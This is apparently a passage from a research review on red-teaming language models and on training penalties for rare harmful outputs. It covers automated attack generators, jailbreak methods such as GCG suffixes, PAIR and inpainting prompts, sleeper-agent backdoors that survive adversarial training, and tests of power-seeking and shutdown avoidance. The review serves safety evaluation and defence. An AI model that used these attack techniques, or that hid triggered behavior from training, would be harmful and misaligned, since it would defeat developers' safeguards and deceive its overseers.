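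The aggregate-risk experiments also showed that the chance of at least one harmful reply could be high even when no single prompt was likely to elicit one, because many small probabilities add up. A developer who looked only at the worst prompt could easily miss such failures.

Two further experiments used more natural measures of failure. In the first, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The average error for worst-query risk fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, these forecasts extended only to 10,000 prompts and covered only failures common enough to find with 100 to 500 replies. In the second, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, like those a business might write for an assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying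 itself. The errors averaged 0.06 orders of magnitude, half the baseline's 0.12, but answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what a model does in open-ended work.

In principle, a developer could turn the forecast into a penalty, since the fitted line depends smoothly on the ten highest elicitation probabilities. Training would then concentrate on those ten prompts, and it might lower the forecast by flattening the line without making unseen prompts safer. Jones and colleagues did not train on their forecasts, but they tried using them to divide a testing budget between a cheap and an expensive prompt-writing model. Using the forecasts, they picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice.

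Extending the line assumes that the worst future prompts will be more extreme versions of the worst ones so far. That is plausible for model B, or for a model whose refusals get less reliable as requests become more persuasive. It fails for model A, whose failing prompts are unrelated to its high-scoring ones. A million samples could give a perfectly straight line, and the one prompt in ten million that contains a hidden trigger would still lie far from it.

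The forecasts also assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by splitting a single set of prompts in two. Angell and colleagues did the same with 7,725 rewritten requests, using a random 30% to predict the worst case among the other 70%, so most of the original requests had rewrites in both parts. In real use, attackers change their prompts in response to the model, and Jones and colleagues leave that case to later work. They also didn't use real traffic. A language model wrote all of their misuse prompts, so their results describe how risk grows with the number of prompts written by that model.

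## Which prompts do red-teaming language models generate, and how often?

A red-teaming model defines a probability distribution over prompts, because it writes by sampling one token after another. The probability of a complete prompt x is

$$q(x) = \prod_i q(x_i \mid m,\, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where m is the meta-prompt, the instruction that tells the model what to write. Jones and colleagues took all their misuse prompts from a distribution of this kind. Its prompts read like ordinary language, unlike random tokens, and they can include requests that no user has made yet, unlike a traffic log. A penalty can average over q directly, which makes q the input distribution D, or it can treat q as a proposal and correct back to some other D. In both cases the developer controls the weighting only indirectly, through the base model, the meta-prompt, the sampling settings and any further training.

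### Four generators for one chatbot

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to write opening questions for a chatbot built on Gopher itself. A smaller model judged whether each reply was offensive. They compared four generators:

- **Zero-shot.** Gopher continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone, with no examples. Half a million distinct questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%.
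- **Few-shot.** The meta-prompt also contained five of the zero-shot questions. Perez and colleagues picked these with probability proportional to exp(r/0.1), where r is the detector's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r near 1 was thus about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r near 0. Offensive replies became more common, and the questions stayed about as varied.
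- **Supervised.** They trained Gopher on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. The failure rate was similar to the few-shot rate, but the questions were less varied.
- **Reinforcement learning.** They rewarded Gopher for drawing offensive replies. In the most aggressive setting over 40% of replies were offensive, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if no one could see it.

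The chatbot and the detector were the same throughout, so the tenfold difference in failure rate comes entirely from the questions. A penalty averaged over the last generator's questions would mostly affect the chatbot's answers about invisibility.

Perez and colleagues also compared the generated questions with questions written by people paid to provoke a chatbot. Questions from a milder version of the reinforcement-learned generator matched the human ones in difficulty and variety, but they drew offensive replies in different ways. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for the reinforcement-learned generators and 2.3% for the zero-shot one. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 did not occur in the human data.

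### What sets the support and the weighting

A language model gives every token some probability at every position, so in principle it can generate any prompt up to the length limit. Common sampling settings exclude many of these prompts. Perez and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Even if a red-teaming model's distribution matched real users' prompts perfectly before this truncation, up to 5% of the tokens in real prompts would fall outside the kept set. A real 20-token prompt might then have only a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of staying inside the set at every step. As many as 64% of such prompts would therefore have zero probability under the generator, and importance weights cannot correct for their absence.

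The sampling temperature changes how likely each prompt is without ruling any out. It is separate from the temperature T of a tilted distribution. At a sampling temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. At 0.5, odds of ten to one between two tokens become a hundred to one, and at 2 they fall to about three to one. These changes compound with each token in the prompt.

The meta-prompt has the largest and most deliberate effect on which questions the model generates. When Perez and colleagues asked for questions about a person's phone number, 3.2% of 100,000 replies contained a phone number. The rate was 11.7% for email addresses and 1.0% for US Social Security numbers. Only one reply contained a home address, which was apparently invented. Ordinary small talk would seldom raise these subjects, so a penalty over the general questions would give such leaks very little weight.

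Within a topic, the base model determines which questions are common. Perez and colleagues warn that a biased generator overrepresents some groups and subjects, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to cover the underrepresented ones. Using Gopher as both the question generator and the chatbot may make this worse, since subjects that are rare in its training data are probably rare in its questions and may also be where the chatbot is least reliable.

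A detector also shapes the prompt distribution when its verdicts are used to select or reward prompts. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of its judge that treated advice to apply ice to the skin as encouraging self-harm. Automated search often exploited errors like this, especially for behaviors that were hard to elicit. A detector with a low false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts can therefore have a high false-alarm rate on prompts from a generator trained against it. To address this, Chowdhury and colleagues had people label the transcripts that the search found, then revised the judge's rules until its verdicts matched the human labels.

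### Why reward training narrows the output

Suppose a developer trains a generator only to maximize its average score, Σ q(x)·score(x), where q(x) is the probability of generating prompt x. An average can't exceed the largest score, so the best q puts all its probability on the highest-scoring prompt. Even moving probability from a prompt that succeeds 80% of the time to one that succeeds 81% of the time raises the average. If several prompts tie for the highest score, generating only one of them gives the same average as generating all of them.

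The training updates push the same way. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, had an attacker model write 16 attacks for each harmful request and scored them against one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Here r_i is 1 if attack i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation over the 16 attacks. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If four attacks succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Each success gets the same value whether the four are separate ideas or one idea written four times. A pattern that happens to be common among the successes becomes more common in the next round, which gives it more chances to succeed again.

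Tava's records fit this account. From the first update, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled an earlier failure. Tava does not claim to have isolated a single cause, and each condition was run only once.

A KL term is the usual protection. It charges the generator for moving away from its starting model, and the ideal result is then the tilted distribution from earlier, in which each prompt's starting probability is multiplied by exp(score/T). For Perez and colleagues the score was −log(1 − r), so the multiplier is

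$$e^{\mathrm{score}/T} = (1-r)^{-1/T}.$$

They gave the KL term a weight of α and the reward a weight of 1 − α, so T equals α/(1 − α) if the KL term is summed over the whole question. At α = 0.4, a question whose reply the detector scores as 99% likely to be offensive is upweighted 1,000 times as much as one whose reply it scores as entirely harmless. Lowering α to 0.3, the setting that produced the "invisible" questions, raises that factor to about 46,000.

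A tilt this strong can produce a narrow generator even if training works perfectly. Multiplying the weight of one kind of question by only about 350 relative to the rest raises its share of the output from 1% to 78%. The starting point was also skewed, because Perez and colleagues began reinforcement learning from the supervised generator, which had already learned from failing questions.

### Novelty, proportional sampling and separate goals

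Hong and colleagues (2024) proposed rewarding the attacker for novelty as well as success, so that it gains less from repeating itself. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which the extra reward is larger the less a prompt resembles all the earlier ones in wording and meaning. This version also rewards randomness in the attacker's choices.

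Lee and colleagues offer an alternative based on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to sample things in proportion to a reward instead of looking for the best one. Their reward for a prompt is

$$R(x) = e^{s(x)/\beta}\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma},$$

where s(x) is the average logarithm of the detector's score over several replies, p_ref is the starting model, and β and γ control how much success and natural wording count. The training loss for a prompt is

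$$\left(\log \frac{Z\,q(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2,$$

with Z a learned constant. The loss is zero for all prompts only when q(x) = R(x)/Z. If the attacker already writes a successful prompt too often, this loss lowers the prompt's probability, whereas reward training would keep raising it. The loss also works on prompts from any source, so Lee and colleagues could train on stored prompts and on samples drawn at other temperatures.

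When γ = 1, R(x)/Z is a tilted distribution with temperature β, the same one that training with a KL penalty would ideally produce for the score s(x). The two approaches can therefore share a target, but they differ in practice in how well training reaches it. Lee and colleagues' REINFORCE baseline collapsed to a single prompt despite its KL term.

They also add a second stage, in which they keep the prompts from the attacker's training that score above set thresholds for success and natural wording, then retrain the original attacker to imitate them, counting each equally. This shifts the weighting again, toward an even spread over the successes found so far.

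The table gives the percentage of results that an automated classifier labelled harmful for 1,024 prompts from attackers trained against one small chat model, Gemma-2b-it. The other columns give the percentages when Lee and colleagues sent the same prompts to models that the attackers had not been trained against. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Attacker training | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
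|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Novelty reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

The REINFORCE attacker's prompts are the most likely to make its own target model fail, but they cover only one failing region. A penalty on those prompts could therefore fall to zero after one small repair to the model. The two-stage attacker is almost as successful, and its prompts reveal weaknesses that many models share.

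The novelty attacker's zeros come from a rival team's rerun of Hong and colleagues' method, which may do better with other settings. They still illustrate the risk that an attacker will generate varied prompts that don't work, which is easier than generating varied prompts that do. In a separate test against Llama-2-7b-chat, the novelty attacker's prompts had an average cosine distance of 0.85, a measure of how far apart their meanings are, and none succeeded. The two-stage attacker's prompts had an average distance of 0.68, and 63% succeeded.

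Later work has mostly tried to make these methods less fragile. *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (2024) added a second network to guide the GFlowNet attacker and got more varied prompts, even with a β that favored success more strongly. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) uses a contrastive version of the loss. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) goes back to rewarding attacks that differ from a reference set. In one comparison, this reward slightly lowered success on the kinds of request seen in training and raised it on other kinds. With some settings, however, it made training collapse, and its developers could not explain why.

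OpenAI researchers took another approach in 2024. They separated the choice of what an attack should achieve from the writing of the attack, and rewarded diversity in the second step. If g is a goal and w(g) is the share of attempts devoted to it, the generator becomes

$$q(x) = \sum_g w(g)\, q(x \mid g).$$

Training changes only q(x | g), so the attacker can't switch from a difficult goal to an easy one. The developer directly controls part of the weighting, but fixing the goals doesn't keep the attacks on a single goal varied.

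### How much variety does training remove?

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The attacker wrote attacks for the same 96 harmful requests in every round and was rewarded only for success. After each update, Tava had it write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests and measured how widely the eight varied in meaning, compared with eight from the untrained attacker. After 24 updates, three separate runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of the original variation. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack worked against the untrained defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

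Two runs became more varied before they declined, and one reached 166% of the original spread after its second update, so a developer who checked early would have seen nothing wrong.

An attacker's prompts seem to narrow more slowly when the defender is also learning. In Tava's follow-up comparison, an attacker facing a fixed defender retained 50% of its spread after 12 updates, while one facing a learning defender retained 89%. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that after about 200 rounds, 86% of attacks used one tactic from a list of 35 when only the attacker learned, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks when both learned together.

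These results do not quite agree, since Tava's attackers narrowed substantially even with a learning defender. This may be partly because the studies measured different things. Five tactics accounted for 99% of the attacks in the more balanced condition, but a tactic can keep its share while the attacks within it grow more alike. Conversely, *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that prompts can be far apart in an embedding model's space without differing in attack style or in the kind of harm they lead to. Neither measure gives the number of failing regions, which is what matters for a penalty.

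### Keeping generated prompts realistic

A varied generator may still write prompts that no user would send. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train "investigator" models that start from a behavior and look for prompts that produce it. They aim at the posterior distribution

$$P(x \mid \text{behavior}) \propto P(x)\,P(\text{behavior} \mid x).$$

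If P(x) is the input distribution D, this distribution is D conditioned on failure, which is the ideal proposal for importance sampling. The factor P(x) favors natural prompts. Training starts with a reverse model, which predicts a prompt from a reply, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the behavior more likely. Reinforcement learning can make the prompts less realistic because it rewards only the behavior.

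Rare behaviors make this kind of training difficult, since an investigator that never sees a success gets no signal. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, addressed this in 2025 with the propensity bound. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann describes it as a mathematical lower bound that uses a separate proposal model to provide a smoother reward. The standard way to build such a bound is as follows. Let p(y | x) be the target's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, and let g be a proposal model that writes only failing replies. Then

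$$\log f(x) \;\ge\; \log \sum_y g(y)\,\frac{p(y\mid x)}{g(y)} \;\ge\; \sum_y g(y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{g(y)}.$$

The first inequality holds because g may not write every failing reply, and the second is Jensen's inequality. If the right-hand side is −9.2, the target fails on x at least once in 10,000 replies. A hundred ordinary replies would have about a 1% chance of including a failure, but the investigator can already use the bound to see whether a small change to the prompt made failure more likely.

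According to Transluce's summary, reprinted in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the lab's bound covers how often and how strongly replies meet a plain-language criterion. Transluce trained agents to write realistic prompts that elicit chosen behaviors in open-weight models.

The bound would be awkward as a penalty. It is a lower bound on f(x), so it can't show that f(x) is small, and training could reduce it by making the target avoid the particular replies that g writes while still failing with different wording. It also concerns only the target's replies to a given prompt, not how often anyone would write that prompt.

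*WeirdChat*, a later Transluce project, has the same gap. Chowdhury and colleagues searched six open-weight models for unexpected behavior and cataloged over 1,300 patterns, including a model that switched to Russian when asked in English about an ethical dilemma. They resampled each prompt many times to estimate how often the behavior occurs, which ranged from about 1% of replies to nearly all of them. These rates apply only to prompts the search selected and don't measure how often users send such prompts, so a pattern with a 1% rate could affect more users than one with a rate near 100%.

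*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses two models to keep generated queries realistic. One writes descriptions of categories, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, and the other writes individual queries that fit a category. Both were trained on public logs such as WildChat. Reinforcement learning then changes only the category writer, so the queries within a category stay varied and natural. A filter also penalizes queries that openly ask for bad behavior. In another version of the method, a language model repeatedly infers a category from the worst queries found so far. Across seven models and 12 principles of conduct, both versions found worse categories than random sampling from the natural distribution did with the same number of queries.

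### Frequency in the generator and frequency in use

None of these generators produces prompts at the same frequencies as users. Suppose one real conversation in 100,000 opens with a question about being invisible, and Perez and colleagues' chatbot replies offensively to half of them. These questions then add 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of failure on real traffic. At that rate, the reinforcement-learned generator produces such questions 78,000 times as often as users do. Perez and colleagues recommend examining small groups of failures as well as large ones, because a failure that is rare among generated questions may be common after release.

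Rates from published benchmarks also aren't forecasts of how often users will encounter a behavior. Bloom, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, for example, generates scenarios for a chosen behavior and reports the share of runs in which the behavior scores at least 7 out of 10. Such rates can still be useful for comparing models.

Importance weights could convert one frequency into the other if both D(x) and q(x) were known, but q(x) is easy to calculate only for a plain language model. The few-shot generator picks five examples at random from half a million, so calculating q(x) for one question would mean summing over about 10²⁶ possible sets of examples. Some search methods, such as those that evolve a prompt through repeated edits, have no usable formula for q(x).

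D(x) is the more serious problem, because a traffic log doesn't contain it. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model, which a developer could fit to past traffic, but small errors would multiply across tokens. If the fitted model's probability is 10% too high on every token, its probability for a 100-token prompt will be about 14,000 times too high. The errors are likely to be worst on unusual prompts, which have the fewest examples in the log and which red-teaming models tend to generate.

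The two-level generator of Rahn and colleagues suggests a partial way out. If training changes the category probabilities from p(c) to q(c) but leaves the queries within each category alone, the importance weight is

$$\frac{p(c)\,p(x\mid c)}{q(c)\,p(x\mid c)} = \frac{p(c)}{q(c)}.$$

The probability of the individual query cancels, and p(c) comes from the original category writer. Rahn and colleagues report how badly the target behaves in the categories they found, but they did not use their system to make this correction. The corrected estimate would refer to the natural distribution as the original models learned it, so any mismatch between public logs and a company's own users would remain.

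Even with correct weights, an estimate can be poor if the red-teaming model generates too narrow a range of prompts. A model that has converged on one successful pattern may almost never generate the prompts that cause most failures in traffic. Random tokens had the same problem as a proposal distribution for traffic. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem for proposals over a model's replies.

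It is often simpler to use the generator to find a failing region and measure how often the target fails there, then use a classifier to count similar prompts in a sample of traffic. If the target fails on half the prompts in a region and a sample of a million real prompts contains none from that region, the region's share of traffic is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so it contributes less than about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to the failure probability. This assumes that the classifier can detect prompts from the region and that the generated prompts are typical of it.

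A developer can also avoid the conversion by choosing an explicit distribution over prompts as D. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does this in RARETRAP, a method for estimating the probability of severe responses under a stated reference distribution. It covers ten open-weight models and also works on commercial models that testers can reach only through an interface. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever both were feasible, but its estimates for rarer events have not been checked this way. The resulting probability is well defined, but its relevance depends entirely on the reference distribution.

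### A distribution that moves

Unlike a log of past prompts, a red-teaming model usually changes while the target trains, because developers keep training it against the target's latest version. The measured failure probability then reflects changes in both models. In Tava's three runs, the median success rate against the current defender rose from 4% in the first three attacker updates to 40% in the last three, even though the defender was training against successful attacks throughout. The attacker had become much stronger, so this rise doesn't show that the defender had become ten times worse. To measure the defender's progress, a developer would have to test it against a fixed copy of the attacker.

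Some movement in the prompt distribution is desirable. In a tilted distribution whose score is f(x), repairing a prompt so that f(x) falls from 1 to 0 divides its weight relative to other prompts by e^(1/T), which shifts the penalty toward the remaining failures. If the target later fails on that prompt again, the weight returns. A trained generator only approximates this. After its output shifts away from a pattern, it may almost never produce that pattern, so if the target starts failing on it again, the failure would go unpenalized until the generator happened to produce the pattern again.

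A generator that has collapsed onto one attack pattern may stay on it even after the target learns to handle it. All 16 attacks on a request then fail, every A_i is zero, and that request provides no signal for finding other attacks. The estimated failure probability would also be close to zero, even if many other failing regions existed. This didn't happen in Tava's runs, where the share of requests that provided a signal rose from 39% to 89%.

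Storing an attacker's prompts offers some protection against changes in the target model. Lee and colleagues kept every prompt their attacker wrote while training against Gemma-2b-it, scored those prompts again on five other models, and retrained the original attacker on the ones that worked. The retrained attackers did much better on the new targets than the original. For another target, this retraining stage took about two hours, while the original search took nearly 42. A developer could repeat the process each time the target changes, which would also recover old prompts that have started working again. Lee and colleagues tested it only between finished models, so we don't yet know whether it can keep up with a model that is still training.

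## What have training experiments shown about failures outside the training prompts?

An experiment that settled which prompts to penalize would vary only the training prompts. Researchers would train three copies of one model with the same penalty, detector and amount of computation. One copy would train on random tokens, another on deployment traffic, and the third on prompts from a red-teaming model. Researchers would then test each copy on all three distributions, on attacks that were not used to train any copy, and on harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse.

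Testing a copy on its own distribution shows only that training worked, while testing it on the other distributions measures generalization, which we can't predict from D alone. The copies would also have to lose equal amounts of ordinary performance, because a model that refuses more requests will look safer on every test.

Several of the language-model experiments below fill a few cells of this grid, but none fills all of it. For image classifiers, Robey and colleagues' tests against random and adversarial pixel changes come close to filling two rows.

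### Penalizing rare outputs with RePULSe

RePULSe, the method that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, is close to a tail-risk penalty. The name stands for Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences. It adds a term to ordinary reinforcement learning that targets outputs the model rarely produces. A second language model, the learned proposal, supplies those outputs. For each batch of prompts, training repeats four steps:

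1. Draw several outputs per prompt from the proposal, and update the proposal to make it better at finding bad outputs that the main model might produce.
2. Give each output an importance weight, so that the sample approximates the main model's own distribution tilted toward low reward.
3. Draw outputs from the main model and compute the usual reinforcement learning loss on them.
4. Update the main model to raise its average reward and, at the same time, lower the probability of the weighted bad outputs.

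If p(y | x) is the main model's probability of output y on prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward, the tilted distribution is

$$\sigma(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)},$$

and each update moves the main model against the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\nabla L_r(x) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla \log p(y\mid x)\big]\Big].$$

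L_r is the ordinary loss, α sets the strength of the added term, and β sets how strongly σ favors bad outputs.

The proposal can become repetitive, much as red-teaming models do. Zhao and colleagues found that when all the samples for a prompt were identical, a simpler training loss made that output even more likely. The loss they chose makes no update in that case. They also tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the bad outputs, but it raised the probability of the least bad ones in each set of samples, and the model quickly learned to produce low-reward text.

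Differentiating log Z(x) gives exactly the average of ∇log p(y | x) over σ, so RePULSe's added term penalizes α times the mean of log Z(x) over prompts. If σ instead kept only outputs below a reward threshold, Z(x) would be the elicitation probability f(x), and the penalty would be the mean of log f(x). Taking the logarithm before averaging gives more weight to prompts on which failure is already rare. The tilted version reduces this effect because harmless outputs also contribute to Z(x) and keep it from reaching zero.

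In practice, RePULSe's importance weights for each prompt sum to one, so a prompt whose proposal samples are all harmless gets the same total weight as one whose samples include dangerous outputs. A kind of prompt's share of the added term therefore depends largely on how often it appears in the dataset, and much less on how often the model fails on it. This makes the choice of prompts especially important.

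### From two tokens to a billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on a single prompt, "This man is a", using the small model DistilGPT2 and outputs of at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the exact probability of a bad one by adding the probability that the first token was bad to the probability that a harmless first token was followed by a bad one. This took about 50,000 model evaluations.

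Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. But reward is a poor measure of quality here, since typical outputs after training were "member member" and "contributor contributor". D also contained only one prompt, so the experiment provides no evidence about other prompts.

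The larger tests used a 135-million-parameter model that wrote up to 20 tokens and a one-billion-parameter model that wrote up to 100. Both trained on 20,000 prompts, which included both ordinary requests and red-team prompts from the ALERT safety benchmark. Separate reward models scored the outputs. Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if it scored below −5 for the smaller model or −7 for the larger one. They chose these low thresholds after reading samples, because nonsense also scores poorly but seldom falls below them.

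The experiments compared each method's average return with its rate of bad outputs. The return is the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. Because of this penalty, and because the original model sometimes produces bad outputs, the model with the highest possible return does too. Reducing bad outputs below that model's rate must therefore lower the return. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off than standard methods for both models tested, although for the smaller one this was true only where bad outputs were already rare. RePULSe updated the main model half as many times as the other methods, to compensate for the extra computation its proposal required. Its advantage was larger when every method got the same number of updates.

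The failures in these tests were much more common than a one-in-a-billion catastrophe. Zhao and colleagues also measured the average return over the worst 0.01% of the smaller model's outputs and the worst 0.3% of the larger model's. They chose these fractions so that the outputs scored about as badly as the "bad" ones, so bad outputs probably made up roughly the same fractions. The method might have more trouble with rarer failures, since the proposal has little to learn from when the model almost never produces bad outputs. The comparison also depended on training close to convergence. With a smaller penalty for departing from the original model, training took longer to converge, and standard methods with twice as many updates did far better than RePULSe.

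Preliminary tests suggest that training on mild failures can reduce severe ones. The tests used a simpler method, which subtracts a fixed amount from any reward below a threshold. A threshold of −3 reduced outputs with rewards below −5 more effectively than a threshold of −5 did, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that generalization explains this. The result concerns generalization across outputs rather than prompts, but a penalty would rely on the same effect to reduce failures on prompts outside its training distribution.

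### Ten attacked prompts

Most of these tests used new prompts from the same sources as the training data, so they measured the failure probability under D. The exception is an attack on ten held-out requests, including how to steal someone's dog and how to commit tax fraud in Portugal. For each request, Zhao and colleagues ran 250 steps of Greedy Coordinate Gradient to find a ten-token suffix that made the model more likely to comply. They then sampled 1,000 replies and counted the attack as successful if any was bad.

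RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate. For the smaller model, it improved the trade-off between success rate and average return, and for the larger one, it helped at higher values of α. Training did not include optimized suffixes, so this is some evidence of protection outside D. The evidence is weak because there were only ten requests, each accounting for ten percentage points of the success rate. Repeating the training with new random seeds (ten for the smaller model, five for the larger) does not make those requests more representative.

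The measure can also stay the same when failures become much rarer. Training could reduce an attacked prompt's elicitation probability from 50% to 1%, and a sample of 1,000 replies would still almost certainly include a failure. A lower success rate therefore means that failures became rarer than about one in a thousand on more of the attacked prompts.

Neither result shows what the prompt mix contributed, because every method used the same 20,000 training prompts and RePULSe changed only how outputs were sampled for them. The resistance to attack might have come from the red-team prompts, the ordinary ones or both. Zhao and colleagues point out that the method works with any choice of prompts, so it could be convenient for running the full grid. Each training run of the billion-parameter model took about 16 GPU-hours, so three input distributions with five runs each would take about 240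 GPU-hours, plus tuning and testing.

### What Redwood's story filter learned from attacks

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an older experiment at Redwood Research that did vary the training examples. A model continued three-sentence story excerpts, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. An injury that the classifier let through counted as a "catastrophe".

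The researchers trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labeled examples from fan fiction and then added attacks in three stages. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased successful ones to produce 12,514 more, and contractors made another 4,904 with an editing tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's injury score. At each stage, the researchers removed an equal number of ordinary examples, so the training set stayed the same size. By the end, attacks made up about 11% of it.

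| Test | Baseline | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary stories | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find an attack with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find an attack without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The measured rate of failures on ordinary stories didn't change, while successful attacks became about twice as hard to find. A developer who looked only at the first row would miss that improvement. Two misses are also too few to establish a rate precisely. Treating them as a Poisson count gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.01% to 0.3% of injuries, so the true rate could have halved or doubled unnoticed.

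Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the tool-assisted attacks that contractors had made against the other classifiers. Later classifiers missed fewer of these, including attacks made with a method that earlier stages had not used. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so most of its remaining failures were left over from earlier classifiers rather than created by training.

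The classifier protected less well against a different style of attack. Contractors attacking the final classifier mostly found ambiguous cases, such as a story that only implied an earlier death. When the researchers used the tool themselves with different strategies, they found examples of direct injury. The doubled search time therefore measures the classifier's performance against one group of attackers, who had also supplied much of its training data.

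### Triggers that red-team prompts don't contain

In the Redwood experiment, learning to recognize one disguised injury helped the model recognize others. Such generalization can't be relied on if a model's failures have a separate cause. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models, which they called "sleeper agents", to behave normally until a hidden trigger appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the hidden behavior could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better.

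Suppose a model has learned to sabotage code when its prompt gives the year as 2032, but sometimes does so for 2031 too. A red team finds 2031 prompts that trigger the sabotage, and the developer trains on them. Training could remove the sabotage altogether, or it could make the model better at distinguishing 2032 from 2031. Either change would reduce the failure probability on the red team's prompts to zero. Unless a training prompt mentions 2032, the penalty would be the same in both cases, and later testing on similar prompts wouldn't show which change had occurred.

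Hubinger and colleagues installed their triggers deliberately, so their result is evidence that such behavior can persist through training but provides little evidence of how often ordinary training creates it.

### Same training, different prompts

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to the full grid in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They argue that adversarial training usually searches hard for attacks around a fixed list of harmful requests, but that the list covers too little of natural language. A model that resists optimized attack strings may still comply if someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense.

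Hu and colleagues' alternative, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates more prompts before training. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They give the model a harmful reply and have it fill in a prompt that might have produced it, a technique called inpainting. For each of 100 harmful behaviors, they generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the target model and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful replies.

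Training perturbs each prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens inside the model, to make a harmful reply more likely, and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any real tokens, so this training, like estimators that extrapolate from activations, covers inputs that no prompt can produce.

The most useful comparison is with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which applies the same perturbations to the standard training requests. Hu and colleagues used the same optimizer settings and number of updates for both methods and tuned the other settings on CAT, so the main difference is the prompts. They also trained a version on the diffusion model's prompts without perturbations.

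The tests used 100 requests from another benchmark and five attacks. GCG optimizes a suffix, PAIR has another language model rewrite the request, and Best-of-N tries many random variations. A direct attack repeats the original request and samples many replies. The fifth, inpainting, also produced DAT's training prompts. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B.

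| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Standard requests, perturbed (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts, not perturbed | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts, perturbed (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

Resistance to one unfamiliar attack was a poor guide to resistance to another. CAT protected well against several attacks not used in its training. Best-of-N, for example, went from succeeding on nearly every request to succeeding on none. But CAT barely helped against inpainting. Training on the diffusion prompts without perturbations gave strong protection against inpainting but very little against Best-of-N.

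On Llama, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of requests with CAT and 36% with DAT. Almost all of this improvement comes from better resistance to the inpainting attack. The separate success rates imply that the other four attacks together broke between 13 and 17 of the 100 requests for CAT and between 8 and 18 for DAT, so the new prompts may not have improved resistance to those attacks at all.

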